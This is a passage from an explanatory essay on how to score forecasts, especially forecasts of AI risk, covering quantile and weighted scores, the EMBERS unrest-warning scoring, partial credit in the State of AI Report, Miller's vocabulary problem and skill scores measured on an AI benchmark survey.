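which counts factors of ten. The 200 is then 3.1 orders of magnitude too low, and the 820,000 is only 0.5 too high. Logarithms have drawbacks, though. Mistaking 10 deaths for 100 counts the same as mistaking 100,000 for a million, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Graders often add a constant to both numbers, but the choice matters. If a forecaster says 100,000 and nobody dies, the error is five orders of magnitude with a constant of 1 and two with a constant of 1,000. They should fix the constant before the outcome is known.

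A single number also hides how sure the forecaster was. Quantile forecasts show this by giving, for example, a value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 90% chance of falling below. For a quantile x at level τ and an outcome y, the penalty is

τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

This rewards honesty. Raising x slightly costs 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below x and saves τ per unit when it is above. The expected cost and saving balance when the forecaster believes that the outcome has probability τ of falling below x. Here are two invented forecasts for the AI group's success rate, both with the real median of 27%:

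| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Penalty if 5.2% succeed | Penalty if 27% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 22% | 27% | 32% | 28.7 | 1.0 |
| Wide | 4% | 27% | 60% | 16.5 | 5.6 |

The wide forecast scores much better on the actual result because it allowed for a very low one. The narrow forecast would have scored better if the median had been right. The Forecasting Research Institute used a quantile score on 12 questions to identify its 15 most accurate participants, who were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

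The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average of the quantile penalty over all levels. For death tolls, a grader can take base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. The score remains proper and is then measured in orders of magnitude.

### Giving more weight to severe outcomes

Even on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster can earn a good score from small disasters while badly misjudging large ones. The weighted version of the CRPS, or threshold-weighted CRPS, corrects for this:

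Σ wₖ(pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the stated probability that the death toll exceeds cut-off k, yₖ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is a weight fixed in advance. With a continuous range of cut-offs, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose two forecasters predict the death toll of the worst AI-enabled attack of the next decade:

| Death toll exceeds | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
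| 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2% | 10 |

Their scores would be as follows, with lower scores better:

| Outcome | A, equal weights | B, equal weights | A, weighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 deaths | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 300,000 deaths | 2.28 | 2.35 | 11.10 | 10.48 |

With equal weights, A scores better than B even if 300,000 people die, although B gave a toll above 100,000 five times the probability that A did. This is because A's advantage at the lowest cut-off is larger than B's advantage at the high one. With the weighted score, B does better if 300,000 people die, but A still does better if the attack kills 3,000.

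The weighted score stays proper because each weight belongs to a cut-off and applies whatever happens. Multiplying the whole score by ten whenever more than 100,000 people die would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Even with weighting, the Brier score is weak at small probabilities, so someone who cares whether the chance of a million deaths is 0.1% or 1% should still use the log score for that cut-off.

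### Size if it happens and size on average

A forecast of a harm's size can refer to how large it will be if it occurs or to how large it will be on average, counting the cases in which it doesn't occur. The two are linked by

expected size = probability of the harm × average size if it happens

In Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers, dividing expected annual deaths by the annual probability of an epidemic gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic without new AI capabilities and 1.4 million with them. Nearly all of the predicted increase, from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year, comes from epidemics becoming more likely rather than larger. A forecaster who reached 14,000 by combining a 14% annual chance of an epidemic with an average of 100,000 deaths would agree with Righetti on the total but disagree on how likely an epidemic is and how many people it would kill.

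An expected death toll is also strange to compare with a single year's deaths. If there is a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people, the expected toll is 14,000, but the year will end with either no deaths or 1.4 million. Someone who always predicts zero will miss by an average of 14,000 deaths a year, while someone who always predicts 14,000 will miss by almost 28,000. As with yes-or-no forecasts, scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome therefore rewards people for ignoring the danger. Under squared error, predicting the expected toll gives the best average score, but one epidemic could then outweigh decades of other forecasts.

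It is better to ask separately for the probability of an epidemic and for its size if one happens. A grader can then score the probability every year and the size whenever there is an epidemic. With the log score, the two penalties add up to the penalty for the whole forecast. If an epidemic killed 150,000 people, the toll would be about a ninth of the predicted average. This wouldn't show that the prediction was wrong, because a few enormous epidemics could raise the average far above the size of a typical one.

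## How much credit should a partly right forecast get?

Anyone who gives partial credit has to decide which errors are small. A rule that looks fair when applied to one forecast may reward forecasters who know the rule for naming a date or place other than the one they expect. The scoring of EMBERS, a system that forecast civil unrest in Latin America, shows how this can happen.

### How EMBERS scored its warnings

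EMBERS began issuing automated forecasts for ten countries in November 2012. It drew on tweets, news, economic data and other public sources, and issued about 40 warnings a day. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it through a contract worth more than $22 million, according to Virginia Tech's *Network Science*. An independent team at the research organisation MITRE used newspapers to compile a record of what happened.

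Each warning named a date, a city, a reason for the protest and the group that would take part, and it gave a probability. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, define its quality as

quality = date score + location score + event type score + population score

Each part runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect warning scores 4, and here higher is better. The parts work as follows:

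- The date score is 1 − min(days off, 7)/7, so a warning loses a seventh of a point for each day of error.
- The location score gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. A city counts only if the state is right too.
- The event type score gives a third each for predicting unrest at all, for its reason (such as housing or wages) and for whether it turns violent.
- The population score is 1 if the warning named the right group, such as labour or education, and 0 otherwise.

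Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, illustrate the scoring with a warning that earned 3.03. They published another version of the example with a different city, and its details give the same total under the rules above:

| Attribute | Warning | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March 2013 | 8 March 2013 | 0.71 |
| Location | Curitiba, in the state of Paraná | Matinhos, in the state of Paraná | 0.66 |
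| Event type | Non-violent, about employment and wages | Non-violent, about housing | 0.66 |
| Population | Education | Education | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 3.03 |

The warning had the wrong day, the wrong city and the wrong reason, yet it received three quarters of the available points. Small changes to the rules would have changed the total. Muthiah and colleagues scored the location in this version by distance. The two cities are 84.5 km apart, so the location scored 0.72 and the total was 3.09. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' formula, 0.33 + 0.66 × (1 − km/300) for cities up to 300 km apart, would have given the location 0.80, for a total of 3.17.

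The event type score could have been much lower, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as similar to the tiered location score, in which an error at one level rules out credit at the levels below. If it works the same way, a warning with the wrong reason gets no credit for correctly predicting that the protest would be peaceful. Its event type score would be 0.33, and the total in the table would be 2.70.

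EMBERS kept date accuracy separate from lead time. Date accuracy compares the predicted date with the actual one, while lead time runs from the day the system sends a warning to the day a newspaper first reports the event. In the example, EMBERS sent the warning on 3 March and the first report came on 9 March, so the lead time was six days, while the date error was two days. Separating them is sensible because a warning sent the night before a protest can get the date exactly right and still leave nobody time to act.

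The quality of the protest warnings fell at first as lead time grew, but rose again at the longest lead times because organisers announce some protests weeks ahead on Facebook and in the news.

### Which protest did a warning predict?

Latin America has hundreds of protests a month, so graders had to decide which one each warning was about. A warning could match an event only if it came before the first news report, named the right country and gave a date within seven days of the real one. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. A program then paired warnings with events to maximize the total quality.

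This procedure favours the forecaster. In a week with many protests, even a poor warning will probably resemble one of them. The program could also match warnings and protests out of order. If EMBERS had issued warnings for 3 and 6 May, and protests followed on 4 and 7 May, the program could match the earlier warning with the later protest because their cities fitted better. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried a version that kept pairs in order. It produced fewer matches and lower quality, but EMBERS still did better than a simple alternative.

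The average quality score includes only matched pairs of warnings and events. Every pair gets a third of a point for the country and another third because a protest took place, so no pair can score below 0.67. Unmatched warnings instead lower precision, the share of warnings that matched an event, and events without a warning lower recall.

In one month's results, EMBERS had an average quality score of 3.11 out of 4, precision of 69%, recall of 82% and a lead time of almost nine days. For comparison, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a base-rate method that generated warnings from the frequency of events over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher than this method under the lenient matching rules and 1.0 higher under the strict ones, probably because a base-rate warning can easily match a protest somewhere in the right country but is less likely to match one near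 the right city. If the smaller margin holds for the month in which EMBERS scored 3.11, past frequencies alone would have scored about 2.7.

IARPA had set targets for the programme's first three years:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, target | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Quality, achieved | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Lead time, target | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| Lead time, achieved | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days |

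EMBERS missed every quality target but easily met every lead-time target. The system still won the programme's forecasting tournament in March 2014, according to Virginia Tech's *EMBERS*. A single score that added lead time to quality would have hidden the difference between them.

The quality score does not include the size of a protest, so a warning can score 4 whether 50 people turn up or 500,000. EMBERS predicted a nationwide protest in Mexico for 1 December 2014, but Muthiah and colleagues count this among its misses because it failed to identify the cities or foresee the scale. In March 2015 it detected the start of a wave of protests in Brazil that drew around a million people, but not the sudden rise in the number of events. Ignoring size may be tolerable for protests, but an AI risk assessment scored this way would get full marks for correctly predicting the type and day of a cyberattack,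 even if it failed to predict that the attack would shut down a country's hospitals.

### What does credit for near misses reward?

Suppose a forecaster believes that a protest has a 45% chance of happening on day 0, a 10% chance on day 3 and a 45% chance on day 6. They must name one date. The EMBERS date score gives these expected values:

| Date named | Forecaster's probability for that date | Expected date score |
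|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 45% | 0.571 |
| Day 2 | 0% | 0.600 |
| Day 3 | 10% | 0.614 |
| Day 6 | 45% | 0.571 |

Day 3 is the best answer, although it is the least likely of the three possible dates. It is never more than three days off, so it earns at least 4/7 of a point. Even day 2, a day on which the forecaster is certain nothing will happen, does better than either of the likely dates.

The score falls by the same amount for each day of error, so the best date to name is the median of the forecaster's distribution. This can mislead readers who don't know the date is a median. A police chief who reads "day 3" will probably take it as the day to expect trouble. AI forecasts could easily have the same problem. If a capability is likely to arrive with a model due in March or with its successor in September, this rule rewards a forecaster for saying June.

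Scoring locations by distance similarly encourages forecasters to name a town halfway between two cities where a protest is likely. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer fixes both problems. For dates, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) then gives credit for being close without rewarding dishonesty.

There is no sign that EMBERS exploited the date formula, but its developers did tune it to the quality score. One component estimated each warning's quality score and suppressed warnings with low estimates. This raised the most common score from around 2.25 to around 3.2, but it also made the system miss more events. Another component checked for unlikely combinations of city, reason and population, and could replace the city with the historically most probable one nearby.

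Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that an unlikely combination could be correct, but it could also come from noisy data or an error in the model. Changing it to a more common one may well improve forecasts on average, but it would also turn a correct warning about an unusual town into a wrong one about the usual place. Many readers of AI risk assessments want early notice of something new, and they may lose the warnings they value most.

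EMBERS scored its probabilities with a version of the Brier score in which the outcome was 1 if the warning matched any event and 0 if it didn't. The Curitiba warning matched an event and had a stated probability of 100%, so it received a perfect probability score despite its three errors. A probability scored this way is the chance that a warning will match some event under the matching rules, which may be far higher than the chance of the protest the warning describes.

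### Splitting the log score into parts

Forecasters can avoid fixed amounts of credit by giving a probability for the whole outcome. A joint forecast of this kind covers the type of event, its timing and its size together, and the rules of probability allow graders to split it:

P(type, timing, size) = P(type) × P(timing, given type) × P(size, given type and timing)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log score of the whole forecast is

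−ln P(type) − ln P(timing, given type) − ln P(size, given type and timing)

Suppose the first major AI disaster is a cyberattack in 2028 that costs more than $10 billion. Two forecasters had given these probabilities to what happened:

| Part | Forecaster A | Penalty | Forecaster B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| In 2028, given a cyberattack | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
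| More than $10 billion, given both | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Whole outcome | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.06 | 2.81 |

Both forecasters gave the whole outcome a 6% chance, so they tie. But A understood the type of disaster better, which would have helped someone choosing which defences to build, while B's better understanding of the timing would have helped someone deciding when to build them. The credit for getting the type right comes from the forecasters' probabilities, so nobody had to choose how many points it was worth. The total score is also strictly proper.

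The part of a forecast with the largest penalty isn't always the worst part. If the possible dates were ten separate years, a forecaster with no idea about timing would have given 2028 a probability of 0.1 and received a penalty of 2.30, which is worse than A's 1.61. If there were only two size categories, A's 0.5 for size was no better than a coin toss, even though its penalty was much smaller. Penalties are easiest to interpret when graders compare forecasters on the same part.

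The split also depends on whether type or timing is scored first. Suppose A had given 2028 a probability of 0.3 across all types of disaster. A's probability for a cyberattack in 2028 is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, so A must have given a cyberattack a probability of 0.12/0.3, or 0.4, if the disaster came in 2028. With timing first, A's penalties are 1.20 for timing and 0.92 for type. These add up to 2.12, as before, but the timing error now looks smaller and the type error larger. Graders should fix the order in advance. Putting type first usually makes sense for AI risks, since it is hard to say much about the date or size of a disaster without knowing what kind it is.

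The log score gives no credit for near misses. When closeness matters, graders can score the type with the log score and the date or size with the CRPS, but the scores are in different units, so someone has to choose weights before adding them.

### Separate tests for earthquake forecasts

Seismologists often avoid a single total. In the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that tests earthquake forecasts, a typical forecast divides a region into small cells. It gives the expected number of earthquakes of each magnitude in each cell over a fixed period. The project then asks separate questions about the result:

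- The number test compares the total number of earthquakes with the total the forecast expected.
- The spatial test takes the observed number as given and checks whether the earthquakes happened where the forecast expected them.
- The magnitude test also takes the number as given and checks whether the mix of small and large earthquakes fits the forecast.

For the last two tests, researchers use the forecast to simulate thousands of earthquake records. They calculate the probability of each simulated record, and of the real one, under the forecast. The forecast fails if the real record is less probable than nearly all the simulated ones.

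The same approach could work for AI incidents that happen often enough to count. Suppose a forecast expects ten serious incidents in a year, of which 70% are fraud, 20% are cyberattacks and 10% are something else. It also expects 10% of them to cost more than $100 million. Here is an invented outcome with 18 incidents:

| Test | Expected | Observed | Chance of a result at least this high if the forecast is right | Verdict |
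|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 18 | 1.4% | Fail |
| Type, given 18 incidents | 12.6 fraud, 3.6 cyberattacks, 1.8 other | 13, 3 and 2 | Not unusual | Pass |
| Size, given 18 incidents | 1.8 above $100 million | 6 | 0.6% | Fail |

The forecaster predicted the mix of incident types accurately but badly underestimated their number and cost. A score like EMBERS's could let the accurate mix make up for the other two errors. A score that doesn't allow this is useful when a user needs every part of the forecast to be reliable. An insurer would probably reject this forecast outright, but a company training its fraud investigators could still use the mix of types.

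Passing a test can mean very little when events are rare. With a 2.5% cut-off at each end, a forecast of ten incidents passes the number test if anywhere from 4 to 17 occur, and a forecast of one catastrophe passes if anywhere from zero to three occur. Running several tests also raises the chance of rejecting a correct forecast. If three independent tests each reject a correct forecast 5% of the time, that forecast will fail at least one of them 14% of the time.

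The number test usually assumes that events are independent. Earthquakes aren't, because they cause aftershocks. One flaw in a popular AI model could similarly cause a cluster of incidents. If the incidents in the example always came in pairs, the forecast would have been for five pairs, and nine would have occurred. The chance of nine or more would be 6.8%, so the forecast would pass. Before counting, graders need to decide whether ten frauds that use the same flaw are ten incidents or one.

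### Half credit in the State of AI Report

Most published AI predictions have no probabilities, so graders use labels such as "partly right". The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and industry, makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them a year later. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. State of AI Report (2026) gives the success rate as 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit.

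If a partial earns a share c of full credit, the success rate is (33 + 13c)/69, which runs from 48% to 67%. Half is a convenient midpoint with no deeper justification. The choice matters more for individual years:

| Year of prediction | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

If only fully right predictions count, the 2025 predictions scored 30 percentage points lower than the 2024 ones. Giving half credit to partly right predictions cuts the gap to 15 points.

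The State of AI Report uses "partial" for a prediction that was directionally right but failed a specific condition. Examples include the right event at the wrong size, or the right trend through the wrong company. The reasons for each grade, which appear in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), show how difficult it is to apply this definition consistently:

- A 2019 prediction required a breakthrough in quantum computing that led to at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough came, but there were only about four start-ups, and the grade was partial.
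- A 2021 prediction required a small image-recognition model to match the leading model's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The best candidate reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both conditions, and the grade was a hit.
- A 2024 prediction said that Apple's research would speed up the move towards AI that runs on personal devices. State of AI Report calls this its cleanest example of the right trend with the wrong protagonist. By its own definition that is a partial, but the grade was a miss.

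Other predictions were graded partially right before their outcomes were fully known. One was that opposition to data centres would sweep the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the grade came out before the November results. A 2023 prediction about an investigation into a generative AI company got a partial with the comment that there was "still time". Giving half credit for an unsettled question means guessing how it will turn out. It would be clearer to mark the data-centre prediction as right about the opposition and pending on the elections.

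The wording of a prediction can also change before it is graded. The State of AI Report has a policy of never editing predictions after publication. But according to a note on its scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a forecast about AI companies and chip makers to "acquires or builds". That edition graded the forecast a hit, partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips.

Similar near misses can count as a hit, a partial or a miss, so a nine-point difference between two success rates is weak evidence about accuracy. These inconsistencies don't suggest that the team set out to flatter itself. It warns readers to be suspicious of partials, and anyone can find the inconsistencies because the team publishes the wording and a reason for every grade, while many forecasters publish neither.

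### "Almost right" and "just off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such excuses in a 20-year project on political experts' forecasts, described in a 2005 book. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were more accurate, but hedgehogs could object that the scoring was unfair because many of their failed forecasts had nearly come true.

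Tetlock tested this objection by giving experts partial credit for the near misses they claimed. This helped hedgehogs catch up, because they had more misses to excuse. But in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

Partial credit has to be large to change which of two sharply opposed forecasts scores better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test this year and another gives 10%. The best system falls just short, so their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01. If a grader counts the near miss as 0.3 of a success, the scores become (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The first forecaster's score is still much worse, and the two are equal only if the near miss counts as half a success.

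Near-miss credit also changes the best forecast. If a forecaster expects a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of a near miss that counts as half, their best report is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 35%. A reader who takes this as the probability of success will think success is more likely than the forecaster does. It is better to ask separately for the probability of passing the test and the probability of coming within, say, five points of the pass mark.

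Partial credit has to apply to everyone, including forecasters whose predictions only just came true, but experts tend not to ask for that. LeCompte notes that hedgehogs defended their own forecasts as near misses but didn't allow their rivals the same defence. Hedgehogs were also uneven in how they changed their minds. They moved their beliefs 80% as far as probability theory required after a successful forecast, but only 19% as far after a failed one. Foxes moved theirs 60% as far after a success and 59% after a failure.

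Tetlock also catalogued the defence that a forecast was "just off on timing", which is sometimes true. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It didn't, but chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. The State of AI Report kept the grade as a miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The forecast still had some value because it identified an important conflict early, but anyone who had acted on its date would have acted about three years too soon.

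The defence that a failed forecast was merely early is much weaker before the event has happened. An expert who uses it then is making a new forecast that the event is still coming. That forecast needs its own date and probability, because otherwise the expert can repeat the defence every year and never be wrong.

### Does the score depend on how attributes are chosen?

Even careful graders face a problem that the philosopher David Miller raised in the 1970s, when philosophers were trying to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý had proposed, roughly, counting the basic facts each theory gets wrong. Miller argued that the count depends on which facts we choose to call basic.

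In his example, the weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose it is actually hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy weather and got two attributes right. Another predicted cold, dry and still weather and got none right. The first forecast seems obviously better.

Miller then described the same weather in other terms. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still:

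| Attribute | Actual weather | "Cold, rainy, windy" | "Cold, dry, still" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Yes | No | No |
| Rainy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minnesotan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arizonan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct on hot, rainy and windy | | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Correct on hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Changing the vocabulary reverses the ranking, even though the forecasts and the weather stay the same. Each list of three attributes describes the weather completely, since anyone who knows that it is hot and Minnesotan can work out that it is raining.

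One reply is that "Minnesotan" is an artificial attribute, built out of temperature and rain, while rain is a real feature of the world. Miller answered that the definitions work equally well in the other direction. Someone who grew up with the other vocabulary could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan" and call that artificial. Defenders of natural attributes respond that logic isn't the only way to choose between attributes. Rain makes things wet whatever the temperature, and a rain gauge can detect it without a thermometer, whereas Minnesotan weather has no such common effect. This seems a good reason to prefer rain in Miller's example, but it helps less with AI risk, where few categories are as natural as rain.

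Here is a case in which both descriptions are reasonable. Suppose a dangerous AI capability arrives in 2029 and effective safeguards follow in 2030. Two forecasters had predicted these dates:

| | Outcome | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | 2029 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Safeguards arrive | 2030 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Years without safeguards | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the attributes are the two dates, D gets one right and C gets none. If they are the capability's date and the length of the unprotected period, C gets one right and D gets none. Both lists are reasonable, because a government planning when to have safeguards ready would care about the dates, and one estimating how much harm could happen during the unprotected period would care about its length.

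Other philosophers, including Ilkka Niiniluoto, accept that closeness to the truth depends partly on our interests. This is probably the most practical reply for forecasting. Graders need a list of attributes that fits the decision at hand, not one that is correct for every purpose. They also need to publish it before the outcome is known, so that nobody can choose the list that favours a particular forecaster.

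The log score of a joint forecast partly avoids Miller's problem. "Cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan" describe the same weather, so a consistent forecaster must give them the same probability, and the total penalty is the same in either vocabulary. This works because the score ignores how close the other possible outcomes were to the real one. The problem returns when graders split the total into parts. C and D might have tied on a joint log score, but whether C's weakness was "the date of safeguards" or only "the date of the capability" would still depend on the list.

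## Did the forecast beat a simple baseline?

A forecast can score well just because the question was easy. Past frequencies alone would have earned much of EMBERS's quality score, for example. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast's error with a baseline's:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

The error can be a distance, a Brier score or any other penalty that is zero for a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0. A worse forecast has a negative skill, with no lower limit, because its error can be any number of times larger than the baseline's. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, gives the example of a baseline that misses the temperature by 2 degrees on average. A forecaster with a skill of 0.25 misses by 1.5 degrees, a quarter less.

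### Choosing a baseline

Three baselines are common. The long-run frequency, which meteorologists call climatology, is how often something has happened in the past. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* describes the usual version for weather, a 30-year average. "No change", or persistence, repeats the latest observation. Trend continuation assumes the recent rate of change will continue.

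Different attributes of an AI forecast call for different baselines:

| Attribute | Suitable baseline | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Each type's share of past incidents | New types have no history |
| Likelihood of a harm | Long-run frequency | The harm may never have happened |
| Magnitude | The sizes of past events | The record may be too short to include the largest |
| Test score | No change over a few weeks, the trend over a year | Scores can jump when a new model comes out |
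| Date of a capability | The date at which the trend reaches it | The date depends on the assumed shape of the trend |
| Uplift | No effect, or the result of the latest trial | The latest trial may have used older models |

A baseline is hardest to choose for a harm that has never happened. A rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of an event in the next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2) if it has happened in s of the past n years. No AI-enabled epidemic occurred in the three years from 2023 to 2025, which gives 20% a year. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI got its name, gives 1.4%. It isn't obvious which start date is right, and a 5% forecast is well below one baseline and well above the other.

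Graders should therefore fix the baseline before they know the outcome. If they wait, they could pick one that makes the forecaster look good or bad, or they might build the outcome into the baseline by accident. The invented forecaster who answered 100 questions about AI tests had a Brier score of 0.228, compared with 0.240 for someone who said 40% every time. That is a skill of only 0.05, but nobody could have known in advance that exactly 40% of the events would happen. A baseline of 30%, chosen beforehand, would have scored 0.250, giving the forecaster a skill of 0.09.

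### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to predict the best AI scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which later analysed the results with the organisers, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expected rapid progress. Half of the respondents thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

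RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, with a score of 1 for a strong human solution. Cybench uses hacking problems from professional competitions, OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified is the software test that also appeared in *AI 2027*. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the table takes the starting scores after that announcement:

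| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast's error | Error of "no change" | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points | 0.96 |

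The Cybench forecast had the largest error in percentage points, but it had more than twice the skill of the SWE-bench forecast. AI's Cybench score more than doubled during the year, so a prediction of "no change" was far off. The forecast was 20 points too low, but its error was still less than half as large as that of "no change". SWE-bench scores rose much less, so "no change" was harder to beat.

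Skill becomes very unstable when the baseline is nearly right. If the SWE-bench result had been 72%, the forecast would have missed by 16 points and the baseline by 0.3, for a skill of about −52. It is best to report the error along with the skill, because a reader deciding how much to trust the next forecast of 62% needs to know that this one was 20 points off.

The starting scores are less certain than they look. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' progress report (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), doesn't count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench because it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The organisers also found that they had given respondents an outdated Cybench score, as OpenAI's o1 model had already scored 45% in a US government test.

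| Benchmark | Starting score | Source of the starting score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | Best score when the survey opened | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | Best eligible score by the end of December | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | o3, best of five attempts | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | Score that respondents saw | 0.57 |
| Cybench | 45% | o1, which the organisers didn't know about | 0.46 |

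The same SWE-bench forecast can therefore have a skill of 0.23 or 0.73, depending on the baseline. The fairest baseline seems to be 55% for people who answered early and 62% for those who answered late, since a baseline should follow the same rules as the question. A baseline of 71.7% is also defensible, because late respondents knew about o3 and could reasonably have expected ordinary single-attempt scores to catch up. Those scores had reached 70% by May 2025. For Cybench, 35% is the right baseline for judging how well respondents reasoned from what they were told, and 45% is better for judging whether their forecast improved on the best public information.

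FrontierMath has a different problem because o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% partway through the survey, so early and late respondents were answering very different questions. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked respondents answered before o3 and 275 after it. Epoch AI puts the early group's median about 30 points below the result and the late group's about 10 points above it. (It writes "30%" and "10%", but these must be percentage points, because o3 had already passed the early median.) Measured against the starting score that each group knew, the early group's skill was about 0.22 and the late group's about 0.40. The combined median was almost exactly right because the two groups' errors cancelled out, so the 0.96 in the table greatly overstates how well either group predicted the result.

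The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, recorded her forecasts about a week before the o3 announcement. In a review on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She would presumably have made a very different FrontierMath forecast after the announcement.

The results are also somewhat uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks untested models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so "no change" compares scores on partly different tests. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which would have given the forecast a skill of 0.85 instead of 0.74.

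Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained it went from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench, and averaged 81% over the five benchmarks. That average is very close to the ideal of 80%, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because everyone was predicting the same five results and only about four in ten of those who answered gave a usable range.

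"No change" is sometimes hard to beat, even in AI. The survey also asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been about 0.45%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. "No change" missed by less than 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast missed by about 1.4, which gives the forecast a skill of roughly −7.

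### Did the survey beat the trend?

AI scores had been rising quickly for years, so a forecaster needs to do more than predict a rise. A fairer test is whether the survey beat a statistical trend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published one in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* in February 2025, a few weeks after the survey closed.

The forecast started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. The researchers fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. The curve flattens because no score can exceed 100%. To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted newer models' scores on six other tests. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

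| Benchmark | Trend for January 2026 | Trend's error | Survey's error | Survey's skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 6.1 points | 7.1 points | −0.16 |
| Cybench | 66% | 16 points | 20 points | −0.25 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

On SWE-bench and Cybench, the median respondent did slightly worse than Pimpale and colleagues' trend. The one-point difference on SWE-bench is five problems out of 500, so it means little, and Pimpale and colleagues also had a few more weeks of information. The survey's large advantage on RE-Bench isn't very informative either, because their RE-Bench data came only from tests in which nobody had tried hard to get the best out of the models, and they warned that their estimate might be too low.

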